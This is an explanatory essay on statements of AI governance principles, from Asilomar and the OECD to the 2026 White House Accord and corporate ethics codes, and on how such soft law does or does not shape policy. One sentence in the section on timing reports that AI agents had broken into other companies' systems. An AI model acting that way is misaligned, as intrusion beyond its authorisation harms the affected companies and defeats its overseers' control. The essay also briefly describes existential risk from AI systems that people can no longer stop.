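# Statements of principles for AI governance by business leaders, international forums and multi-stakeholder bodies

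## What a statement of AI principles is and how it can affect policy

A statement of AI principles is a public text about how people should develop, use or govern artificial intelligence. It has no legal force by itself. Researchers, company heads, foundations and governments have published hundreds of them, mostly since 2015. An early, well-known example is the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of researchers and executives in California. A recent one is the Dumfries House Principles, a list of ten that King Charles III presented in London on 4 December 2026. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

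Lawyers class statements of AI principles as soft law, meaning written norms that states or companies accept without a legal duty or a court to enforce them. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gary Marchant, also counts technical standards, certification programmes and professional guidelines as soft law. *Soft law 2.0* reports that researchers at Arizona State University, who tried to count all soft-law programmes on AI, found 634 published by the end of 2019, including 158 sets of principles and 344 recommendations or strategies. Only 20 of the 634 dated from before 2015. Governments started about a third of them, so soft law includes more than industry self-regulation.

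### Forms and issuers

Statements of AI principles commonly take six forms. An open letter is a text that anyone who agrees may sign, usually in their own name, like the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. An ethics code is a list of values that an organisation adopts for its own work, such as Google's AI principles. Governments negotiate an intergovernmental recommendation inside a standing organisation, as they did with the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a policy forum of 38 mostly rich countries. A summit declaration closes a single meeting of governments, such as the one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. A company commitment is a specific public promise, such as the one several developers made around the AI summits to publish their safety policies for frontier models (general-purpose models that are among the most capable of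 their time). In a signed accord, named parties put their names to one text, as President Trump and leaders of six AI companies did with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in that title refers broadly to AI, following Trump's preferred term.

A statement's effect depends a good deal on who issues it. A company can make its code part of its employees' working rules and its contracts with suppliers, but it cannot bind competitors and can rewrite the code at any time. A foundation that organises a letter cannot oblige anyone to follow it, but it can attach conditions to its grants. Scientific journals have used this kind of leverage in stem cell research. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports that the top journals in that field publish only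 authors who show that they followed the agreed standards.

Intergovernmental bodies have more authority, but it is limited. The OECD's council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it chose a weaker instrument for AI. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best, but no legal obligation. The G7 and the G20 are groups of governments that issue joint texts and cannot legislate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in its survey of instruments, lists the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code, which has eleven commitments for developers of advanced models, as "voluntary". In March 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI by consensus, with more than 120 countries as co-sponsors. Multi-stakeholder bodies,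 which bring together companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups, have no power to make law, but they are the most common source of international texts. In the Arizona State database, groups that combined governments, companies and non-profits led about half of the international programmes.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) observes that soft law is the only instrument directly available to non-state actors, such as business leaders and scientists, for ordering their dealings with one another. The paper gives three dimensions along which an agreement can be hard or soft. Precision is how exactly the wording fixes the required conduct, obligation is how firmly the parties commit themselves, and delegation is how far they hand interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Relaxing any of these makes an agreement quicker to reach but usually weakens compliance.

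The White House Accord is soft on obligation, precision and delegation. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A company can't be shown to have violated a belief. The signatories use "will" only to promise to meet regularly to set standards. The accord provides for an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither establishes a common auditor appointed by government nor specifies a single testing method.

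Principles can also appear in binding law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty's obligations are written as principles that each country puts into effect through its own law, and countries can choose how to apply them to private companies. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Whether a text with "principles" in its title is binding therefore depends on what kind of instrument it is and whether it is in force.

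### Signing, endorsing, adhering and drafting

News coverage often treats these four acts as one. Signing means putting a name to the text, and it matters whether the person signs as an individual or for an organisation. Attending a meeting about a statement does not count as signing it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

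To endorse a statement is to approve it publicly, and endorsers may have had no part in writing it and take on no task under it. The G20's leaders endorsed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's when they "welcomed" them in June 2019. Adhering is narrower and has a formal meaning at the OECD. An adherent is a member country, or a non-member that has chosen to join the recommendation, and is expected to make its best efforts to follow it. The OECD text has 47 adherents. The International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2024), a business federation, describes them in a draft position paper as countries that have "endorsed" the principles, which understates their undertaking.

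Helping to draft a statement of principles does not commit a participant to everything in it. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and research worked on the OECD principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of governments then used their work to develop the draft recommendation, which the OECD's council adopted. An expert in the group could have opposed a clause that was kept or supported one that was dropped. Participants' views are even harder to determine for the Dumfries House Principles, which were drafted in confidential discussions. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez principios* (2026) states in its headline that the companies agreed the principles with the king, but the article describes a voluntary text drawn up with participants from those companies. Only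 the headline implies that each company accepted every line.

### Existential and economic risk

One of the two main kinds of danger in these statements is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. It could arise from AI systems that pursue unintended aims and that people can no longer stop, or from people using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The category is narrower than "very serious harm", since an attack on a power grid could kill many people without ending humanity's control over its future.

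The economic risks are job loss, unequal gains (owners of AI grow rich while others gain little or lose) and concentrated market power, where a few companies control a technology that everyone else depends on. The OECD's preamble lists labour-market transitions, inequalities and competition among its concerns. Its recommendations to governments include training, social protection for displaced workers and steps to see that the benefits of AI are "broadly and fairly shared". In the Arizona State database, education and displacement of labour had more excerpts than any other theme, at 815. That figure counts passages rather than documents and covers school curricula as well as redundancies, so it is poor evidence that unemployment was the drafters' main worry.

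Researchers who study AI risk have often treated near-term and distant dangers as competing concerns. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen describe a divide between "short-term" risks such as bias and misinformation and "long-term" ones such as extinction, which they think has hindered public debate. Many statements nevertheless cover both existential and economic risk, partly because of who writes them. Trade unions and labour ministries raise concerns about work, AI researchers raise concerns about loss of control, and a statement that needs all their signatures tends to include both. The risks are also connected, because a system that could do most paid work would also be hard to contain, and the same few companies would own it.

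Statements of AI principles vary greatly in how much space they give to economic matters and to the risk of extinction. The Dumfries list includes prudence at the technological frontier, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and decent work. The OECD text has several paragraphs on economic matters and does not mention extinction. Its closest provision, which governments strengthened in 2024, is that people should be able to override, repair or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

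### Five degrees of uptake

Uptake is how far others adopt a statement after its publication. It has five degrees: others may endorse the statement, reuse its wording, base an institution or company procedure on it, turn it into a legal duty, or enforce that duty.

Suppose forty scientists and executives publish a letter containing the sentence "Outside experts should test the most capable AI models before release." A minister praises the letter and two more companies sign it. The principle has now been endorsed, but no outside expert has tested a model yet. The next spring, seven governments issue a summit declaration encouraging "testing by outside experts before release, where appropriate". This reuses the letter's wording, but "where appropriate" adds a loophole. One of the companies then writes into its release policy that an independent laboratory must have each new model for thirty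 days before launch, and the minister's department opens a testing institute. The principle is now a procedure that people follow, though the company could delete its rule at any time. Two years later, parliament creates a legal duty by requiring any developer that spends more than a set sum on training a model to commission an outside test and file the report before release. The duty is enforced when a regulator with staff and the power to fine discovers a developer that filed nothing, and fines it.

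The original sentence contained little of what the developer finally has to do. The forty signatories never settled which models count, who qualifies as an outside expert, how long the test lasts or what happens to a company that skips it. Other people made those choices later, and their choices could have left the sentence with almost no effect. For many real texts, nobody ever makes those choices. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce adapting to the future of work* (2025) found that ethics codes in the Gulf states often demand "algorithmic transparency" without audit procedures or thresholds for raising an alarm. The Arizona State researchers found that about two-thirds of their 634 programmes had no public mechanism to ensure that the programme delivered.

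A statement of principles need not gain legal force step by step. A legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory by naming it in a statute. Lawyers call this technique incorporation by reference, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends it for technical standards. Lawmakers can also leave a code voluntary but give companies a legal benefit for following it. Under a "presumption of conformity", a company that follows the code counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses this test to decide which voluntary codes to include in its survey of regulation, and leaves out codes that merely anticipate a future law. It classifies instruments by formal legal status rather than practical effect, although a statute that nobody enforces may change less than a journal's rule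 about what it will publish.

Non-binding principles, or soft law, have sometimes helped prepare for binding law. Wallach and his co-authors cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 without binding force, as a case of states trying out commitments before formalising them. But principles can also be used to resist binding law. According to the primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), many organisations that proposed ethical guidance for AI argued strongly for self-regulation, and in many cases internal guidance became an argument against binding rules. Critics call it ethics washing when an organisation adopts principles to look responsible or to avoid regulation without changing what it does. This is hard to prove from the text alone, because sincere and cynical codes can read the same. The organisation's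 procedures and budgets are better evidence.

### Evidence that a statement caused a policy

Four kinds of evidence can connect a statement to a later policy: explicit citation, matching wording, shared drafters and timing.

Explicit citation is the easiest kind of influence on policy to check. Recital 27 of the European Union's AI Act refers to the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on international principles records. The reference shows that lawmakers knew the guidelines and chose to acknowledge them. However, a recital is part of an EU law's preamble and creates no duty of its own, and legislators can cite a respected document to lend authority to a decision they had already made.

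Distinctive wording shared by two documents can reveal unacknowledged borrowing. "Transparency" is too common to be useful evidence, since 43% of the programmes in the Arizona State database contain general language on it. A shared sequence of principles is stronger evidence. Brazil's national AI strategy lists five principles, starting with inclusive growth and ending with accountability. They are the OECD's principles, under the same headings and in their original order. The second heading, "human-centred values and fairness", is the one that the OECD used in 2019, before it revised the text. Two committees would be very unlikely to write that list independently.

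If someone helped write a set of principles and later advised on a bill, that shows how an idea could have passed from one to the other, but the person may have held the idea before either text existed. This evidence also requires knowing who took part in the drafting. The OECD published the membership of its expert group, but if a process is confidential, outsiders cannot trace a clause to the person who asked for it.

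Timing is the weakest of the four, although it can rule out the influence of a statement that came after the policy. Hundreds of soft-law texts were in print by the end of 2019, so dates cannot show which of them influenced a given AI law of the 2020s. A statement and a law may also share a cause. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) attributes the shift from voluntary codes towards formal regulation, which it dates to about 2020, to public controversies that included the abuse of AI in policing and immigration. Such controversies can prompt both a letter and, a month later, a bill that the letter did not influence. The order of events can also mislead, since companies may publish principles because they expect a law.

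Timing alone doesn't show that a statement of principles influenced a policy. In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development and for rules requiring outside audits. The White House Accord followed about two weeks later. It includes outside audits but not the slower pace, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Both texts also came after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which would have given a government a reason to want audits even without Amodei's statement.

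## Early warnings and the Asilomar principles, 2014 to 2018

Researchers and philosophers had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for decades, but the subject reached a wide public only in 2014, when famous people from outside the field took it up. In May, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell argued in the *Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that a machine able to redesign itself would improve faster and faster, while slow biological evolution would hold humans back.

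Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October, he compared building it to "summoning the demon". He said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, but didn't say what it should involve. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015 that he expected machines to take on many jobs before they became superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it properly. A few decades after that, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He didn't suggest that governments should act.

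Many AI researchers thought the danger was remote. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real advances in one part of the field with progress towards a machine that has intentions. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, said in January 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell disagreed, arguing that a machine can be dangerous without malice, because a very capable system with a badly specified goal will pursue it at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention.

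### The Puerto Rico letter and Musk's grant

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, tried to turn this dispute into a research programme. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) names Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its founders, and Musk, Hawking and Russell among its advisers. In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists to a conference in Puerto Rico, and published an open letter on research priorities.

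The letter was far milder than the warnings. Its signers recommended more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and they did not mention extinction, regulation or a pause. An accompanying paper described the research, part of which concerned economics and law, including the effects of automation on employment and liability for self-driving car crashes. The technical research fell under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified, and validity means checking that a system with those properties doesn't behave in unwanted ways. Security means protecting a system from deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control means being able to correct it after it has started running. A researcher could support all of this work without believing that a machine would ever threaten humanity, and Horvitz was among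 those who signed the letter.

Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research in the same month. In July 2015 the institute announced a first round of grants, worth about $7 million, for 37 projects chosen from roughly 300 applications. Some of the money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford studied how a system could learn what people want by observing them. Others worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI and on human control of weapons. The largest grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. The grants paid for work that some researchers would not otherwise have done.

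### How the Asilomar conference chose its principles

Two years later the institute held a second conference, at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. This time the aim was to agree on how people should develop and manage AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the stages of drafting. Before the meeting the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on managing it. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into candidate principles. Then they surveyed the invitees, collected corrections and new proposals, and revised the list heavily.

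At Asilomar, participants discussed the candidate principles in small groups, which improved some and added others. In several cases they could not agree on the wording of a principle and produced competing versions. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, but other accounts give a little more than 100, which is much more plausible for an invitation-only meeting that worked in small groups. At that size, about a dozen objectors could block a principle. The 90% threshold favours general wording, because each specific detail, such as a deadline, a named regulator or a ban, gives someone a reason to vote no. The organisers also chose the voters and wrote the first list, so 90% approval shows agreement among their guests and is little evidence of what AI researchers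 as a whole thought.

Support for a principle could also hide disagreement about its meaning. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville both signed the principle against assuming upper limits on AI capabilities. Weld told the institute that he agreed with it but that it bothered him. He read it as a hint that superhuman AI was close, and he was much more worried about job loss and about terrorists using AI. Yampolskiy defended the principle with a comparison to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case.

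### What the 23 principles contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are divided into three groups. Five "research issues" cover the goals and funding of research, relations with policy-makers, openness among researchers and cooperation between competing teams. Thirteen principles on "ethics and values" include safety, privacy, responsibility, human control and the use of AI in court. The last five, on "longer-term issues", concern systems much more capable than those of 2017. Some principles are fairly precise, such as the one that a competent human authority should be able to audit the explanation for any judicial decision involving an autonomous system, but most are much looser.

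Two principles deal with economic risk. Under "shared benefit", AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Under "shared prosperity", the wealth it creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Neither specifies how broadly to share or by what means, such as taxes, public ownership or wage rules. A company could argue that a free product used by a billion people satisfies both, while its shareholders keep the profits. The list does not name unemployment or monopoly, although the World Economic Forum had published forecasts of job losses a year earlier. The closest reference is a research question about how to grow prosperity through automation while "maintaining people's resources and purpose".

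One participant, the leading Montreal AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, connected the economic principles with safety. He told the institute that people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society, so a more egalitarian world would be safer. The principle itself does not include this argument.

The arms race principle reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It doesn't rule out the weapons themselves. A state that built them without provoking a rival would comply, and two states that bought them slowly might too. The institute's own open letter of July 2015 had gone further and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The principle also isn't addressed to anyone in particular. Governments run arms races, but the people voting at Asilomar were mostly researchers and executives, who could at best refuse to work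 on such weapons. A separate principle, "race avoidance", covers competition between AI companies and calls for development teams to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety.

Weld was troubled by the "capability caution" principle, under which "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts disagree. The principle discourages assuming that AI will stall at some level, but not that it will soon surpass everyone at everything. This follows from treating the matter as one of safety, where underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. Weld replied that overestimating also does harm, because it draws attention from nearer problems.

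The principle on catastrophic risk is the only one of the 23 that mentions existential risk. It says that planning and mitigation for such risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the harm an event would do multiplied by its probability, so no one can work out how much the principle requires without estimating that probability. For a disaster that would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives if the probability is one in a million and 80 million if it is one in a hundred. Brooks and Russell could both have accepted the principle and drawn opposite conclusions about how much to spend.

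Hawking had described recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and repeats the cycle. The Asilomar participants wrote that systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but they did not propose a ban. Almost all the other principles use "should", so the drafters evidently meant this one to be firm. But they did not specify which measures count as strict or who would check them. The words "designed to" also leave a gap, because a company whose engineers use an AI system to write most of the code for its successor could claim that it had never designed the system to improve itself.

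The last principle, "common good", is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and should benefit everyone, not just a single country or company. This restricts the purpose of superintelligence but not who owns it, so a private company may build it if the company's aims meet this standard. The principle includes no procedure for judging those aims and assigns the task to no one.

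Blue and Hogan find vagueness elsewhere in the list. The first principle contrasts "undirected" intelligence with "beneficial" intelligence, although directed intelligence can also do harm. The right to control personal data covers data people generate but omits data others collect about them. Blue and Hogan also object that the drafters never defined AI or settled what counts as a benefit and for whom. These complaints are fair if the text was meant to guide policy, but they have less force if it was meant to show that rival researchers could agree on anything.

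### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute opened the principles for signature after the conference. They had over 1,500 signatories by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017), whose staff had helped to draft them. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hawking, Musk, Russell, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the signatories. The institute adds that AI research leaders at Google, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles. They did so as individuals, without any commitment from their employers.

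By June 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed the principles, 5,720 in total. The institute's counter still showed that figure more than two years later, so people had apparently stopped signing, unless the counter was no longer being updated. Politicians tended to exaggerate the signatories' standing. A 2018 California resolution called the researchers "the world's leading AI researchers", and its 2023 successor called the others "leaders in government, industry, and academia", though anybody could add a name on the website.

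### California's resolutions

The principles' one clear success with a legislature came in California. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution endorsing them, ACR 215, in April 2018. He told Techwire that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and cited the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple among the signatories as a reason to take the principles seriously. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly adopted the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, by 39 votes to none.

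The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), or ACR 215, is a concurrent resolution, which states the common opinion of the two houses. It does not go to the governor and does not make law. In it, the legislature reproduces all 23 principles, "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI and for public policy, and instructs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to its author. That instruction is the only duty the resolution imposes. Developers need not follow the principles, state agencies need not consult them, and legislators may vote against them. The institute announced that California had "adopted legislation", but conceded in the same announcement that the principles do not establish enforceable policies.

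In June 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, the Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on 14 August, as CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows. Nine days later the Senate sent it to its judiciary committee, where it stayed. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as "Engrossed - Dead", meaning it passed one house and expired. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), from a widely used database of AI laws, wrongly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the two-year session, so the date probably marks when the resolution lapsed.

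A staff analysis for California Assembly members shows how loosely people can read a text before endorsing it. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the principles put wellbeing ahead of corporate profits and encourage uses that benefit the environment, but none of the 23 principles mentions profits or the environment. It also says that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat", one page after reproducing the principle on existential risks in full. No organisation registered support or opposition, which is understandable because nobody stood to gain or lose from the measure.

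A second Californian resolution of 2023 used the principles to support a stronger measure, a six-month federal moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) shows that the resolution quoted the Asilomar principle on the importance of planning for advanced AI, which that spring's pause letter had also quoted. The resolution never left its first committee.

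The California legislature did adopt a different set of AI principles that year. In a resolution on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, it committed itself to "examining and implementing these principles in its legislation and policies" (CalMatters, 2023). No court would enforce that commitment either, but it is a promise about the legislature's future conduct, so voters could check whether members had kept it, which ACR 215 does not allow.

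### Vermont and the companies

The case for influence in Vermont is weaker. Representative Brian Cina's bill H.263, on the state's use of automated decision systems, went to a House committee in February 2021. According to the Vermont General Assembly's *H.263* (2021), the committee took it up at six meetings that spring and heard from two former members of the state's AI task force, several officials, a university professor and a businessman. The committee merged it with another bill, H.410. In *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a press release by the consumer group VPIRG, Cina attributes much of the combined bill to the task force's recommendations.

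The resulting law is still in force. The chapter it created, the Vermont General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence*, requires a government office to propose a code of ethics for the state's AI systems, update it every year and report to legislators on how those systems affect residents. In 2026 the legislature extended an advisory council on AI to 2030. A committee may hear about a set of principles without using them, and the chapter does not cite the Asilomar principles or borrow their wording, so the task force is the better-documented source of the law.

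The Asilomar principles had little visible effect on company rules. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 makes related promises, to use advanced AI for the benefit of all and to avoid a race in the late stages of development that leaves no time for safety precautions, but it does not mention Asilomar. Google's AI principles, published two months later, do not mention it either. Senior people at both companies signed the Asilomar principles, but that alone does not show that the companies' ideas came from there.

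### The comparison with the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

The choice of venue referred to an earlier conference. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that a modified virus or bacterium could escape from a laboratory. In Blue and Hogan's account, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a moratorium in 1974, and researchers observed it voluntarily. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar for four days to agree on the conditions for starting again. They settled on physical and biological barriers to contain new organisms. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines that biologists had to follow to receive its funding.

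The 2017 meeting lacked several of these steps. Nobody had stopped work beforehand, and the institute did not call for a pause until six years later. The participants in 1975 dealt with a hazard that they understood well and could reduce with known methods, which Berg later gave as the reason for their success. Most important, a funding agency was ready to make the rules a condition of its grants. The biggest AI laboratories in 2017 belonged to companies that paid for their own research, and no public funder had similar leverage over them.

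Critics of the 1975 meeting think it left scientists with too much control. Berg and his colleagues counted it as a success partly because it spared them stringent government regulation. The historian of science Ben Hurlbut objects that the scientists chose which questions to discuss, so they considered how to do the research safely but the public never got to discuss whether it wanted the research or who should profit from it. Blue and Hogan apply this objection to AI. They think the institute used the prestige of Asilomar to promote longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, while keeping the public out and leaving the industry to set its own rules.

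Blue and Hogan have good evidence on who took part. Attendance was by invitation, and the public could read and sign the principles but not change them. Well-known critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini neither attended the conference nor signed the principles. Their absence shows in the text, which has no principle on discrimination, although racial bias in software was already a prominent subject in 2017. Blue and Hogan overstate their case on longtermism. Only five of the 23 principles concern the longer term, and the list deals more with privacy, responsibility and human control than with extinction. Their claim that the meeting limited public dispute is harder to establish. They do not identify a law that legislators dropped or weakened because of the principles, and the institute's 2023 call for a pause provoked a much larger public argument than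 any in 2017.

People had doubts about the model before anyone applied it to AI. In 2000 many of the 1975 organisers met again at Asilomar with historians, ethicists and officials and concluded that the original approach no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had made it hard to trust scientists to govern themselves. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

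The organisers' defence is that the people who build AI have a particular responsibility for it. The Future of Life Institute argues on its project page for the *Asilomar AI Principles* that meetings of experts from industry and academia improve common understanding. Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's AI policy work in 2018, said that AI needed new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics". If competition between laboratories is the danger, the competitors have to take part, and they may speak more freely in a small meeting. That is a good reason to invite Google and OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why the institute could not also have invited Gebru or Buolamwini, or consulted the public before the final vote.

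## Company and multi-stakeholder ethics codes, 2016 to 2020

The Asilomar list was one of many sets of AI principles published between 2016 and 2020. Others came from technology companies, engineers, universities, a Chinese research institute and a Vatican academy. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard comparison of such texts, recalls feeling in early 2018 that she heard about a new set every other day (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020). *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 guidelines, 129 of them published between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018.

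Corrêa and colleagues link this boom to a run of scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising without their consent. Corrêa and colleagues make this link tentatively, since investment in AI was also growing fast in those years. They add that the industry responded to demands for regulation by quickly proposing its own rules.

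Codes also took little effort to produce. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, counted the words in 21 prominent guidelines, and Microsoft's list was 75 words long.

### Six codes and their authors

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a non-profit in which companies and civil society groups could work out good practice together. Apple joined four months later, and the founders gave half the board seats to people from outside the companies. Under the partnership's eight tenets, members promise, among other things, to work to protect privacy, to make AI systems understandable to people, and to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. The tenets include no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken one.

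Some wording from the partnership's tenets reappears in the Asilomar principles. The partnership's members promise to ensure that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible", a phrase repeated in the Asilomar principle on shared benefit. They also want "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI researchers, which became "cooperation, trust, and transparency" at Asilomar. The tenets came out four months before the conference, and the Asilomar organisers began by collecting existing documents, so they very probably took both phrases from the companies.

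The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional body that also writes technical standards, including the one for wi-fi. In 2016 it convened several hundred volunteers to write *Ethically Aligned Design*, a handbook for people who build autonomous systems. They published two drafts for public comment and a first edition in March 2019. Its general principles include human rights, well-being, people's control over their own data, and the competence of a system's operators. Hagendorff found that the first edition, at 108,092 words, covers 18 of the 22 issues he looked for, more than any other text in his sample.

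The Université de Montréal consulted the public on its Montreal Declaration, whereas the Asilomar meeting was by invitation only. It presented a draft in November 2017 and spent the next year discussing it with more than 500 people in workshops open to ordinary citizens. The final version, of December 2018, has ten principles. One is democratic participation, and another states that only human beings may decide to kill. Hagendorff reviewed 21 guidelines and found that only this one dealt with democratic control of AI or prohibited using AI systems to impose a particular way of life on people. However, the consultation took place mainly in Quebec, and the organisers still wrote the text.

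The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with leading Chinese universities and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Hagendorff, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology backed them. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance, and include caution about applications that could have huge effects on employment, cooperation to avoid a malicious AI race, and continued research on the risks of superintelligence. Chinese academics seem to have paid them little attention. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a review of Chinese scholarship, found 110 papers that referred to ethical guidelines. The most frequently mentioned domestic text was a set of government principles, which appeared in 21 papers, while Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics appeared in 37.

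The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, presented the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister signed it with the academy. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The signatories also encouraged new forms of regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition, which was unusual in a text signed by companies. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023. The Rome Call is the only document from a religious institution among the 200 that Corrêa and colleagues collected.

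OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory when it published its charter in April 2018. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised not to help anyone use AGI to harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promised, as no other developer had, to stop competing with and start assisting another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. As an example of when this would apply, it gave a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. That is more exact than anything in the Asilomar principles, but OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI.

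### Google and Project Maven

Google wrote its principles because its employees objected to a military contract. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Most of its staff learned of this in early 2018. Several thousand signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Google's head of cloud computing told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

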